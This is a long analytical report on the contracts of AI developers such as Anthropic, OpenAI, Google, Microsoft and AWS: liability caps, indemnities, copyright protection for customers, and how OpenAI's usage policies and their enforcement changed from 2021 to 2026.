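The owner may not have $3 million in any case. Zuva, a company that makes contract-analysis software, pointed out in a 2023 review of AI contracts that a customer with an indemnity still has to pay if the developer behind it goes bankrupt. Likewise, a customer with $200,000 in the bank can pay the developer at most $200,000, even if its indemnity is uncapped. The indemnity also gives that customer less reason to be careful than it seems to, because the customer can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article on "judgment proof" defendants.

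Suspension is probably the more effective threat against small deployers. Anthropic can suspend a customer once it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy. It owes nothing for the business the customer loses, apparently even if that belief is wrong.

### Other business terms

Google (2025) sells its models to businesses under general terms for its cloud services. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud company, does the same with Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. These terms and OpenAI's agreement have much in common with Anthropic's terms.

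| Seller | Date of terms | Warranty about quality | Liability cap | Third-party claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2025 | None | 12 months' fees | Claims related to inputs and other customer data, or to uses that break the usage policy and certain other rules |
| OpenAI | May 2025, with the same exceptions to the cap in January 2026 | The service will match its documentation | 12 months' fees | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to uses that break the agreement |
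| Google Cloud | October 2025 | None | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | Claims arising from the customer's applications, projects or data, or from uses that break the acceptable use policy or restrictions |
| AWS (Bedrock) | June 2026 | None | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | Claims concerning any use by the customer or its users |

All four sellers exempt the customer's indemnity from the cap. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the relevant clause from OpenAI's current agreement, which has the same exceptions as the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas found that agreement still in place on October 21, 2026.

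The sellers differ most in what the customer must cover. AWS customers must cover any third-party claim about their use of the service, even if they and their users followed every rule. They must also pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its employees spend answering related subpoenas. In September 2025 AWS added references to the legal limits on its indemnity and liability clauses, though those limits presumably applied already.

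AWS uses this agreement for data storage and web servers as well as AI, so its broad indemnity can't stem from a particular concern about language models. Google's customers must likewise indemnify it for breaches of an acceptable use policy that also covers other cloud services. Anthropic may therefore have taken the practice of tying indemnities to usage rules from cloud computing. But on October 12, 2026, Google extended its use restrictions and the customer's indemnity to breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

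Google's terms are more lenient than Anthropic's about breaches. Google generally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy before suspending the service, but it can suspend immediately if the customer broke certain restrictions.

In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI drops the ban on indirect damages when a customer breaks its use restrictions, so it could claim lost profits from the customer, up to the cap. The ban also stops protecting OpenAI if it fails to follow its own security measures. OpenAI makes no such exception for wrong or dangerous output, so it accepts more liability for its data security than for its model's answers. OpenAI largely controls its security, but the harm from a wrong answer also depends on how the customer uses it.

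### How the terms changed after 2023

Anthropic used to offer deployers much worse terms. Zuva compared the public contracts of 13 providers in April and May 2023. Anthropic's terms of March 29, 2023 required users to indemnify Anthropic and gave them no indemnity in return. They capped Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever was greater, but did not cap the customer's. OpenAI and Stability AI, an image-generation company, also had one-way indemnities. Some companies already offered better terms. The Canadian developer Cohere had promised since April 2022 to cover its customers against intellectual property claims, and Zuva thought Microsoft's terms for Copilot "pretty reasonable", with a 12-month cap and a duty on each side to defend the other.

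The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and excluded most kinds of damages. The institute identified Anthropic's indemnity as the most far-reaching. Businesses that used Anthropic's models through the API had to cover essentially any claim related to that access, even if they had complied with the terms.

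The study concluded that deployers got no enforceable assurance of quality, but for OpenAI it cited the general terms of use rather than the *Business terms* (2023), which had covered API customers since August 28. The business terms warranted that the service would match its documentation and included an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Still, that warranty gave little assurance of accuracy, and the indemnity was worth at most a year's fees because OpenAI's liability cap applied to it. The study also reports that all five developers limited their liability to $200 or the price paid, but its own table shows no such limit for Meta.

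The next version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated November 14, took both sides' indemnities out of the cap and extended OpenAI's indemnity to claims over training data. A deployer paying $60,000 a year got much better cover against copyright claims, but it also lost the limit on what it might owe OpenAI over its own users' conduct.

By January 2024 Anthropic's terms had the same structure. Anthropic indemnified customers against claims over patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights. It also replaced the customer indemnity that the institute had criticised with one covering customers' prompts and rule violations. Anthropic has since extended its own indemnity to all intellectual property rights.

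OpenAI has since asked more of its customers. Its Services Agreement replaced the business terms on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The November 2023 terms made customers cover claims related to input, but the Services Agreement makes them cover claims related to "Customer Content", which in the 2023 terms meant input and output together.

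Developers thus accepted much more of the intellectual property risk within about a year, but hardly any more of the risk that output is inaccurate. Subject to exclusions, they will now pay without limit if a model's output copies someone's photograph captions, but they still don't promise that the captions it writes will match the photographs.

### Whether deployers can carry the risk

In the debate over the EU's AI Act, some people wanted to regulate only the businesses at the end of the chain, expecting that these businesses would then demand information and guarantees from developers. The Future of Life Institute replied that developers gave no such guarantees in their contracts. It argued that most deployers are small companies without the power to negotiate, and that they probably don't know how much risk they are accepting. In its view, the clauses leave them with an "insurmountable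 due diligence burden".

One argument for leaving the risk with the deployer is that only the deployer knows what it will use the model for. In the kitchen example, Anthropic might see the price list and Claude's answer, but not the contract a fitter signs relying on that answer. If such a customer had a 1% chance per year of losing $2 million, covering that loss in full would cost Anthropic an average of $20,000 a year, a third of the customer's fees. The deployer can also add human review, buy insurance or decide not to automate a task.

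Both sides are partly right, because the size of a risk depends on how often the model fails and how much harm each failure does. The deployer knows more about the harm, and it can learn something about the frequency by testing. If it runs 1,000 old price lists through Claude and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, provided that future lists resemble the old ones. In the example they didn't, because the supplier changed the layout. A test of this size would also probably miss an error that occurs once in 50,000 lists, which a company processing 10,000 lists a month would encounter about every five months.

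A better objection to the indemnity for users' misconduct is that the deployer lacks information. It can identify its users, but whether a swindler can trick Claude depends heavily on training and safeguards that only Anthropic can change. Anthropic also sees attacks across many customers, while the deployer sees only its own. Both can help prevent the harm, yet the deployer bears the whole cost unless one of the exclusions applies. Limiting the indemnity to careless deployers would give deployers a reason to vet their users without making them cover failures of Anthropic's safeguards. But the two sides would argue in every case about what counts as careless, and Anthropic would pay for misuse by people it can't identify.

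The EU eventually regulated developers directly. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. This should help with the missing information, but it doesn't determine who pays when a model fails.

### Terms the public can't see

All of this concerns the standard contracts. Zuva suspected in 2023 that high-value customers had negotiated better terms, and the standard contracts allow for this. Google's terms don't apply to customers who signed an "offline variant", and Anthropic allows changes that both parties sign.

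The government versions are a rare exception to this secrecy. OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity for federal buyers, while Google kept it in its US government terms but made it subject to federal and state law. The two approaches may have the same effect for a federal agency because of the federal law on open-ended indemnities.

Private customers can't rely on that law and have to negotiate each change. A bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude may have a higher cap or a narrower indemnity than in the public terms. If Anthropic has ever promised a customer a minimum level of accuracy, that promise would be better evidence of its confidence in Claude than anything in the public terms, but outsiders couldn't read the contract.

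## Microsoft's copyright commitment and the indemnities that followed

Apart from Cohere, the first companies to cover customers against claims over output were sellers of narrow tools. In June 2022 GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, agreed to cover users of its programming assistant if they switched on a filter for suggestions that matched public code. Adobe made a similar promise for its image generator in June 2023, and the stock-photo company Shutterstock did so in July. *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content*, a history of these promises by the law firm Proskauer, points out that they meant little to the wider market because they were limited to uses such as coding and image generation.

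### The promises of 2023

Microsoft went much further on September 7, 2023, when it promised to defend commercial customers and pay any judgment or settlement if they were sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants or the assistants' output. The promise took effect on October 1 (Microsoft, 2023). In November the company extended it to businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

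In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar (2023), Microsoft's president and its chief legal officer, presented the promise as an answer to customers worried about lawsuits. They argued that Microsoft charges for Copilot, so it should deal with any legal trouble Copilot causes. They added that Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims for roughly two decades and had built filters to make infringing output less likely.

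Google followed on October 12 with two indemnities, one for training data and one for output. The first applies when someone sues a customer because Google trained a model on the plaintiff's work. Suggs and Venables (2023) wrote in *Shared fate* that this was "not a new protection", since Google's general indemnity already applied, but that many customers had asked for explicit confirmation. The output indemnity covered Google's assistant in Docs and Gmail and a range of cloud products. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that Google's press release did not mention Bard, the company's consumer chatbot at the time.

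OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield" at a developer conference on November 6. It applied to "generally available features" of ChatGPT Enterprise and the developer platform. The Shield apparently excluded the two main products launched that day, GPT-4 Turbo and a toolkit for building assistants, because OpenAI released the first as a preview and the second as a beta.

Anthropic announced its own indemnity on December 19. By then such promises had become standard for paying business customers, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

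| Developer | Announced | Customers covered | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 7, 2023 | Paying commercial users of Copilot; Azure OpenAI customers from November | Copyright claims over use of the product and its output |
| Google | October 12, 2023 | Users of listed Workspace and Cloud products | Intellectual property claims over training data and output |
| OpenAI | November 6, 2023 | ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers | Copyright claims; the contract named training data eight days later |
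| Anthropic | December 19, 2023, in force January 1, 2024 | Paying API customers; customers on Amazon Bedrock from January 2 | Patent, trade secret, trademark and copyright claims over training data and output |

OpenAI's indemnity has since come to cover more kinds of intellectual property, but it is less clear about training data. Loeb & Loeb's *ChatGPT to Indemnify Business Customers for Copyright Claims* (2023) observed that the Shield seemed to apply only to copyright, while the current output indemnity applies to any "intellectual property right". The Services Agreement of May 2025 no longer mentions training data. It covers claims that OpenAI's "Services" infringe, which probably includes claims that the underlying model infringes, but OpenAI's customers can't be as sure of this as Anthropic's can.

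### The exclusions

OpenAI lists six circumstances in which its output indemnity does not apply. The list in force since November 13, 2026 is the same for API customers and organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic and Microsoft have similar lists, but small differences in wording can determine whether a customer is indemnified at all.

| Circumstance | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, June 2025 | Microsoft, June 2026 |
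|---|---|---|---|
| Someone should have known the output would infringe | No cover if the customer or its end users should have known | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from a use the customer should have known infringes | No cover if the customer should have known its use was likely to infringe |
| Safety features | No cover if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant one | No separate condition, but use must comply with the terms | No cover if the customer disabled or evaded them; some customers must add others |
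| Edited output | No cover | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit | Covered, unless the customer should have known the edited version was likely to infringe |
| Output combined with other products | No cover | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the combination | No separate condition for output |
| Input | No cover if the customer or its end users had no right to use it | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the input, even if the customer had the right to use it | No cover if the customer lacked sufficient rights |
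| Trademark claim over output used in trade | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| Content from third parties | No cover if it came from a third party's offering | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from combining output with it | Cover only for products on Microsoft's list |

The "should have known" exclusion removes many of the claims that a customer would most expect. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their film characters. A business that puts a generated Darth Vader on a T-shirt can't plausibly say it didn't know the character was protected by copyright. The indemnity is worth more when output resembles an obscure work that the customer has no way to recognise.

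OpenAI also considers what end users knew. If a user of a greeting-card app asks for a copy of a living artist's work, the app's owner may lose its indemnity for that card even though it never saw the request. Anthropic's and Microsoft's versions of this exclusion refer only to what the customer knew.

Careless staff can easily trigger the exclusion for input. For example, an employee who pastes a competitor's brochure into Copilot and asks for something similar probably had no right to use the brochure that way. Directions on Microsoft (2023) quoted an analyst who thought this condition might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft.

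Microsoft requires the most from businesses that build on Azure and can configure the safety features themselves. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a page of Microsoft's technical documentation, requires them to give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material, and keep a report of the results. A product that writes text also needs two filters, one that blocks known protected text and one that blocks attempts to trick the model. If the product shows text before the filter finishes checking it, Microsoft does not cover any text that the filter later flags. A customer making a claim must prove that it met these requirements.

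Microsoft pays for a copyright lawsuit only if the deployer has done safety work that Microsoft can't do for it. According to SAMexpert, a software-licensing consultancy, this condition has applied since August 2026 even to customers who leave the default settings unchanged.

### A marketing firm is sued

Suppose a marketing firm uses an image model to draw a fox in a yellow raincoat for a garden centre's spring posters. A designer gives the fox a watering can in a photo editor, then uses another company's layout software to place it beside the garden centre's name. The illustrator of a little-known children's book sues the firm, alleging that the model copied her fox. She wants $30,000, and the firm's lawyers estimate that defending the case would cost $200,000.

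Under OpenAI's terms the firm may get no indemnity, because it modified the output and combined it with software that OpenAI doesn't provide. Either fact triggers an exclusion, even though the watering can has nothing to do with the resemblance.

The firm could reply that this reading would make the indemnity almost worthless. Businesses use the API to put output into their own products, so nearly all of them combine it with something. California law, which usually governs the contract, tends to interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. An arbitrator might therefore apply the exclusion only where the change contributed to the claim. But OpenAI could reasonably answer that its separate indemnity for the services themselves excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from a modification or combination, and that it left those words out of the output indemnity, perhaps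 deliberately.

Anthropic does use those words for output. If Claude had drawn the fox by writing code, Anthropic would probably have to defend the firm, because the alleged copying was in the drawing before the designer touched it. If the illustrator's fox also carried a watering can and her claim relied on that detail, Anthropic could refuse to cover the part of the claim that came from the edit. The firm couldn't ask an arbitrator to interpret ambiguous wording against Anthropic, because under the contract neither side counts as the drafter.

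Microsoft does not exclude editing as such, so coverage depends on how the firm made the picture. If it used a paid Copilot with fixed safety settings, it is probably covered. If it built its own image tool on Azure, Microsoft requires no extra filter for images, but the firm still needs the instruction against infringement and the test report, and would lose coverage if it had never tested the tool.

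The Commitment's conditions are also "additional" to those in the customer's main licence. According to Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, Microsoft's standard defence applies to a product "not combined with anything else". Microsoft could try to apply this condition to the poster, but the phrase describes the software Microsoft supplies, and the Commitment deals with output separately.

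Some facts would have defeated the firm's claim under all three contracts. If the designer had uploaded a page of the book and asked for a similar fox, the firm would have had trouble showing that it had the right to use the page and didn't know about the risk. If the illustrator had registered her fox as a trademark and sued over its use in advertising, none of the three contracts would have covered the lawsuit.

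The garden centre isn't the developer's customer, so if the illustrator sues it too, it will ask the marketing firm to pay. If the firm promised the garden centre an original poster, it may owe money for breaking that promise, and it's doubtful that the developer's indemnity would cover that claim.

### What the promises leave out

OpenAI excludes beta services from all its indemnities. A business that wants the newest features therefore often has to accept the copyright risk until OpenAI makes them generally available, by which time OpenAI has had time to see what goes wrong.

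OpenAI's indemnity does not cover Prompt-to-Voice. ConductAtlas' *API Output Indemnification By OpenAI* dates the exclusion to October 17, 2026, when OpenAI added the feature to its terms, so OpenAI refused this risk from the start. The ban on copying a person's voice without consent can't be the whole reason, since OpenAI has a similar rule for likenesses in images and still indemnifies customers for those. It must think voices are riskier for some other reason, perhaps because it can't easily check whether a synthetic voice sounds like a particular person.

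OpenAI's output indemnity for ChatGPT covers "Enterprise" customers, defined as those on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The definition omits ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies, although the same section of the terms covers that plan for other purposes. Business customers still have the indemnity for the services themselves, but it excludes claims arising from their content, which includes output. A small design studio on the Business plan may therefore have no protection for the ChatGPT images it publishes.

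Microsoft can also change its list of covered products without much publicity. In June 2026 it removed the Commitment's label from Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, according to SAMexpert. Microsoft did not list the removal in its *Summary of Changes*. In August it reworded its definition of a covered product to refer to "any Copilot", which may or may not include Copilot Studio. Subscribers have some protection against such changes because Microsoft keeps the terms of an online subscription fixed until renewal.

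In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI similarly promised not to materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent. Anthropic makes no such promise, although changes to its terms aren't retroactive.

These indemnities don't cover people who use free products and seldom cover individuals who pay, as Newman and Sawicki's survey of consumer terms showed. Anthropic limits its indemnity to "paid use" of its business services.

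The largest omission is harm unrelated to intellectual property. Suppose the marketing firm's model also writes a leaflet falsely stating that a rival garden centre sells diseased trees, and the rival sues the firm for defamation. No developer in the table above has promised to cover such a claim. If the rival also sues OpenAI, the firm may have to pay for OpenAI's defence, because the May 2025 agreement requires the firm to cover claims related to its content.

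A similar gap exists for patents. If Claude designs a hinge and a manufacturer builds it, Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims that the hinge infringes a patent. The indemnities also don't cover injury or bad advice. The Microsoft document that promises to cover copyright claims also requires customers to indemnify Microsoft if they use its online services where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Customers must cover any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft itself was negligent, and no liability cap applies.

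### Why developers accepted this risk

Customer demand explains the timing of the copyright indemnities well, but it can't alone explain why developers accepted this risk. Microsoft and Google both said they were responding to customers' concerns, and once Microsoft had made its promise, a rival that refused to match it would have had to justify the refusal to corporate customers' lawyers. But customers would surely also like a promise that output is accurate, and three years later they still don't have one.

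Convention explains part of the difference. Software companies had long promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims, so their lawyers could extend an existing clause, but they had no equivalent for defamation or bad advice. OpenAI and Anthropic still used one-way indemnities in early 2023 despite this convention, and it doesn't explain why a developer would cover pictures but not voices.

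A copyright claim is also easier to price than most claims over a wrong answer. In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages, usually between $750 and $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but a customer who infringes wilfully will usually have lost the indemnity. If one customer in 10,000 faced a claim each year, and each claim cost $300,000 to defend and settle, the indemnity would cost a developer an average of $30 per customer per year, or 0.05% of what a customer paying $60,000 a year spends.

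This argument works better for a single copied work than for many, because statutory damages add up across works. A product that reproduced 1,000 registered photographs could lead to $30 million in statutory damages. Owners can instead claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, which have no fixed maximum. A fault that made a model repeat the same protected picture could also affect thousands of customers at once. Developers accepted these risks without a cap, so they must have thought them unlikely or thought they could limit them.

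Filters are the most plausible way to limit copyright claims. A developer can compare output with a collection of protected text or public code and block a match before anyone sees it. It can't check accuracy this way, because no database contains the correct answer to every question a customer might ask. The indemnities' exclusions fit this explanation, since OpenAI and Microsoft both withdraw cover from customers who turn the filters off. Images fit it less well, because Microsoft's required safeguards include no image filter, although Microsoft may run one itself.

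The last explanation is that developers expected to win in court on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They made their promises before any American court had decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted work was fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled on the question in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

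Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It compensated authors for how Anthropic had acquired their books and left them free to sue over Claude's output. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this. The biggest known payment is therefore a poor guide to what an output indemnity might cost.

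The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic suggests that promising to cover customers against claims over training data costs a developer little. For authors who object to training, the obvious defendant is the company that copied their books, which also has more money than most of its customers. A marketing firm that types a request into Claude hasn't copied any of those books. Anthropic would have had to fight or settle the lawsuit even if it had promised its customers nothing. Developers may have been more comfortable with this part of the indemnity because they expected to win on fair use, but they didn't need to be confident of winning to offer it.

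Fair use is a weaker explanation for the output promise. A court that allows a developer to train a model on a picture can still object when the model produces a near copy of it. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, both by storing them in its models and by reproducing them in answers to simple requests. It held OpenAI responsible for those answers, not the users who had asked for the lyrics. Where courts take this view, a developer may have to pay for some copied output even without an indemnity, so promising to protect the customer costs it less than it seems.

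It's hard to find out whether any customer has used these indemnities. The best-known lawsuits, such as those by the *New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft and by Getty Images against Stability AI, are against the companies that build or sell the models. A claim against a small business might end in a private settlement negotiated by the developer, since all these contracts let the party that pays control the defence. The public would then not learn the amount, or whether the developer first tried to rely on an exclusion. The authors' lawsuit did not lead Anthropic to withdraw its indemnity, which was still in its public terms in late November 2026, more than a year after the company agreed to the settlement.

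## OpenAI's usage policies from 2021 to 2026

Business customers must cover OpenAI's legal costs if someone sues the company over a use that broke its usage policies, so they need to know what the policies forbid. In 2021 they could find out by asking, because OpenAI reviewed products before launch. Since November 2022 most customers have had to judge for themselves, and OpenAI looks for violations while its models are in use.

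### Approval before launch

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 models through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model. Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product. Reviewers asked who would use the product and how risky and open-ended it was. An open-ended tool that writes anything on request is easier to misuse than one that only summarises meeting notes.

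According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 programming book, OpenAI considered a product live once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. OpenAI could cut off anyone who launched without approval. It asked applicants on its review form for a video of the product handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and usually responded within two business days.

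OpenAI could review products one by one because there were few of them. It reported just over 300 live applications in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In November 2021 it dropped its waiting list and published a list of forbidden content, including hate, spam, political campaigning and adult material (OpenAI, 2021). It said it banned adult material because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it intended to allow some of these uses once the system improved. So a developer may ban a category because it can't police it, even if it thinks much of the category is harmless.

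OpenAI also wrote its early rules for the misuse it expected, and some of its guesses were wrong. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it explained that it had limited the length of generated text because it was worried about propaganda, and earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations. By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes its risk assessments had not emphasized, such as advertising dubious medical products.

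### From review to monitoring

On October 25, 2022, OpenAI began letting customers launch apps without waiting for its decision. They still had to submit a registration form, where OpenAI asked them to confirm that they followed its rules and were sending it an ID for each end user. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer welcomed the speed but worried about spending months on a product only to learn after launch that it broke a rule.

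Two weeks later OpenAI also dropped the registration requirement, and from November 9 it relied on a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks after that it released ChatGPT. Approving prompts in advance would have been impractical with millions of people using it.

The change moved some responsibility to customers. Under the old system, a customer whose approved product caused harm could point out that OpenAI had reviewed it. Now the contract makes a customer solely responsible for misreading a rule. But monitoring covers what people actually do with a product, while the reviewers saw only a plan and a short video.

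In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules about applications and its rules about content into a single policy, which it rewrote in January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists of prohibitions in the new version, one of which applied universally. People whose custom chatbots broke the rules could lose their place in OpenAI's store.

The 2024 rewrite also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. OpenAI described its new principles as easier to remember and apply. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new text emphasized legality over safety, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

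On October 29, 2025, OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all its products. The same bans have since applied to people using ChatGPT and companies using the API.

### The policy of November 2026

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026, after 30 days' notice. OpenAI bans some uses outright, such as real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. It allows others on conditions. For example, a licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence, and a human must review high-stakes actions. Other uses, including national security and law enforcement work, need OpenAI's approval first.

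OpenAI can also exempt a partner from some of the rules, based on who the partner is, what it wants to do, and which safeguards it offers. The exemption covers only that partner and that use. Permissions already written into a customer's contract also continue, as OpenAI explains in *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). An outsider therefore can't be sure from the public list of prohibited uses that no customer is engaged in them.

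The other new approval requirement applies to "model-access intermediaries", services that let customers use OpenAI's models directly. For example, a website that sends people's questions to whichever developer's model they choose needs approval, but a recipe app that uses a model to suggest dinners doesn't. OpenAI gives no reason for this rule, but an intermediary can make it hard for OpenAI to see who is using its models, so a banned user could return through one. The rule also lets OpenAI decide who resells its product.

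Everyone else is subject to monitoring. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists OpenAI's tools, including classifiers (models trained to recognise a type of content), reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. People review some cases, and users can report others. According to OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual result is a warning or a blocked answer, and the company bans accounts only for egregious behaviour.

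According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it decides to ban a user. It may also close the user's other accounts and, in some cases, contact the police. Users can appeal. Automated enforcement can go wrong for many people at once. A user replying in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, another thread on the developer forum, refers to a "mass suspension event" on July 5, 2026, which OpenAI later described as resolved in its status updates.

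OpenAI may test or remove the apps that other companies offer inside ChatGPT, but under its terms for those companies, it has no obligation to monitor them. If it accepted that duty, a person harmed by an app could more easily argue that OpenAI was at fault for missing the problem.

### Training other models on the output

A company can improve its model by training it to imitate a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their output to help train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. For example, customers may not use ChatGPT to score a rival model's answers or to choose the rival's training examples. The ban also applies to a contractor that sells material for such training but never trains a model itself.

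OpenAI's stated reason is safety, because training on its output "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over." This danger is real. If a startup trained a model on 200,000 of ChatGPT's answers to chemistry questions, the model would learn some chemistry. It might also learn to refuse dangerous requests if the answers included refusals, but the startup could delete those. The new model would also lack the safeguards that OpenAI runs outside its own model, such as filters and account bans.

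The rule's scope fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. The rule depends on whether the new model competes with OpenAI's, whereas a rule concerned only with missing safeguards would depend on how capable the model is and how well its developer protects it. The rule bars a rival with excellent safeguards from training on the output, but it lets a company with no safeguards use the output to train a specialised model for its own laboratory, as long as the company breaks no other rule. OpenAI could reply that a model good enough to replace ChatGPT is probably capable enough to be dangerous, and that it can't inspect a rival's safeguards.

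The commercial rule is also older than the safety explanation. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, surveyed 30 developers and found that 16, including OpenAI, banned customers from using their models to build a competing service. Six others explicitly banned training on output, and eight did neither. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had no section on training. OpenAI presents the new one as a clarification of existing restrictions, which suggests that it added a safety argument to a rule it already had for other reasons.

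Other developers have different rules about training models on their models' output. Meta changed its licence in July 2024 to let people train models on the output of Llama 3.1, which Klyman thinks may have been an attempt to gain market share. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's output without its permission, even one that doesn't compete with Claude.

### Testing without permission

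OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing," a term it doesn't define, and separately bans circumventing its safeguards. An academic who wants to test whether ChatGPT would help a teenager hide an eating disorder is supposed to get permission first. Under OpenAI's section on training, customers may use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking within the limits of the training rule. Measuring how often a model gets medical facts wrong is therefore presumably allowed, but checking how often it gives dangerous medical advice could count as either evaluation or safety testing.

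*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It checks each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, against the other four companies' terms. It concludes that the terms prohibit red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The terms also create problems for less adversarial research. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI restricts classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Both are common tasks in psychology and social science. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict impersonating humans, which could rule out an experiment in which participants don't know whether they are talking to a chatbot. OpenAI required its approval for national security research but, as Davidson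 and colleagues noted, provided no direct link for requesting it.

Davidson and colleagues read contracts and didn't interview researchers, so they can't tell how many studies the terms have stopped. Some academics probably run studies the terms prohibit and hope the developer won't object. But a researcher who loses an account halfway through a study may be unable to finish it, and a university's lawyers may refuse to approve a project that breaks a contract.

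These objections date back to at least April 2024, when Klyman, in a post on the same policies, cited a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for good-faith safety research. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

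Developers have a decent argument for requiring permission. A researcher who tries 500 ways of getting a model to explain nerve agents looks much like a terrorist doing the same, and anyone who got caught could claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour could solve part of this problem by requiring people to register their tests and report what they find, but developers would still have to check who those people are.

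In practice the developers have kept control over who tests their models. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) "without prior authorization" and lets cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI can exempt chosen partners. Either company can turn down a researcher who is likely to embarrass it. Anthropic does accept standing permission when its customers test other companies' computer systems, if the work is within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme or vulnerability disclosure policy.

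### What developers banned in 2024

Klyman's survey is the best available baseline for judging how unusual OpenAI's rules are. He read the 30 policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic prohibited 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute, based in the United Arab Emirates, six.

These counts are a better measure of a policy's detail than of its strictness, because all 30 developers also banned content that breaks the law. A policy that only forbids illegal content still prohibits ransomware, as does one that lists malware by name.

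Misinformation and harassment were the most common explicit bans, with 26 developers each. Only 21 named child abuse material or other harm to children, and only seven named weapons. Klyman interprets the high figure for misinformation as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. A simpler reason may be that child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the general ban on illegal use already covers it, whereas a developer that wants to forbid falsehoods that are legal has to ban them explicitly.

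Bans on legal content therefore reveal more about which risks developers accept, as Klyman also argues, because no law forces developers to adopt them. Nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. The law explains much more of what developers ban in China, where Baidu and DeepSeek forbade content that subverts state power or damages national unity, in wording taken directly from government safety requirements.

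Klyman found that developers with downloadable models banned slightly more uses on average (24.5) than developers that kept control of their models (20). One possible reason he gives is that a developer gives up less by banning a use when it can't enforce the ban.

### Sexual content, politics and hacking

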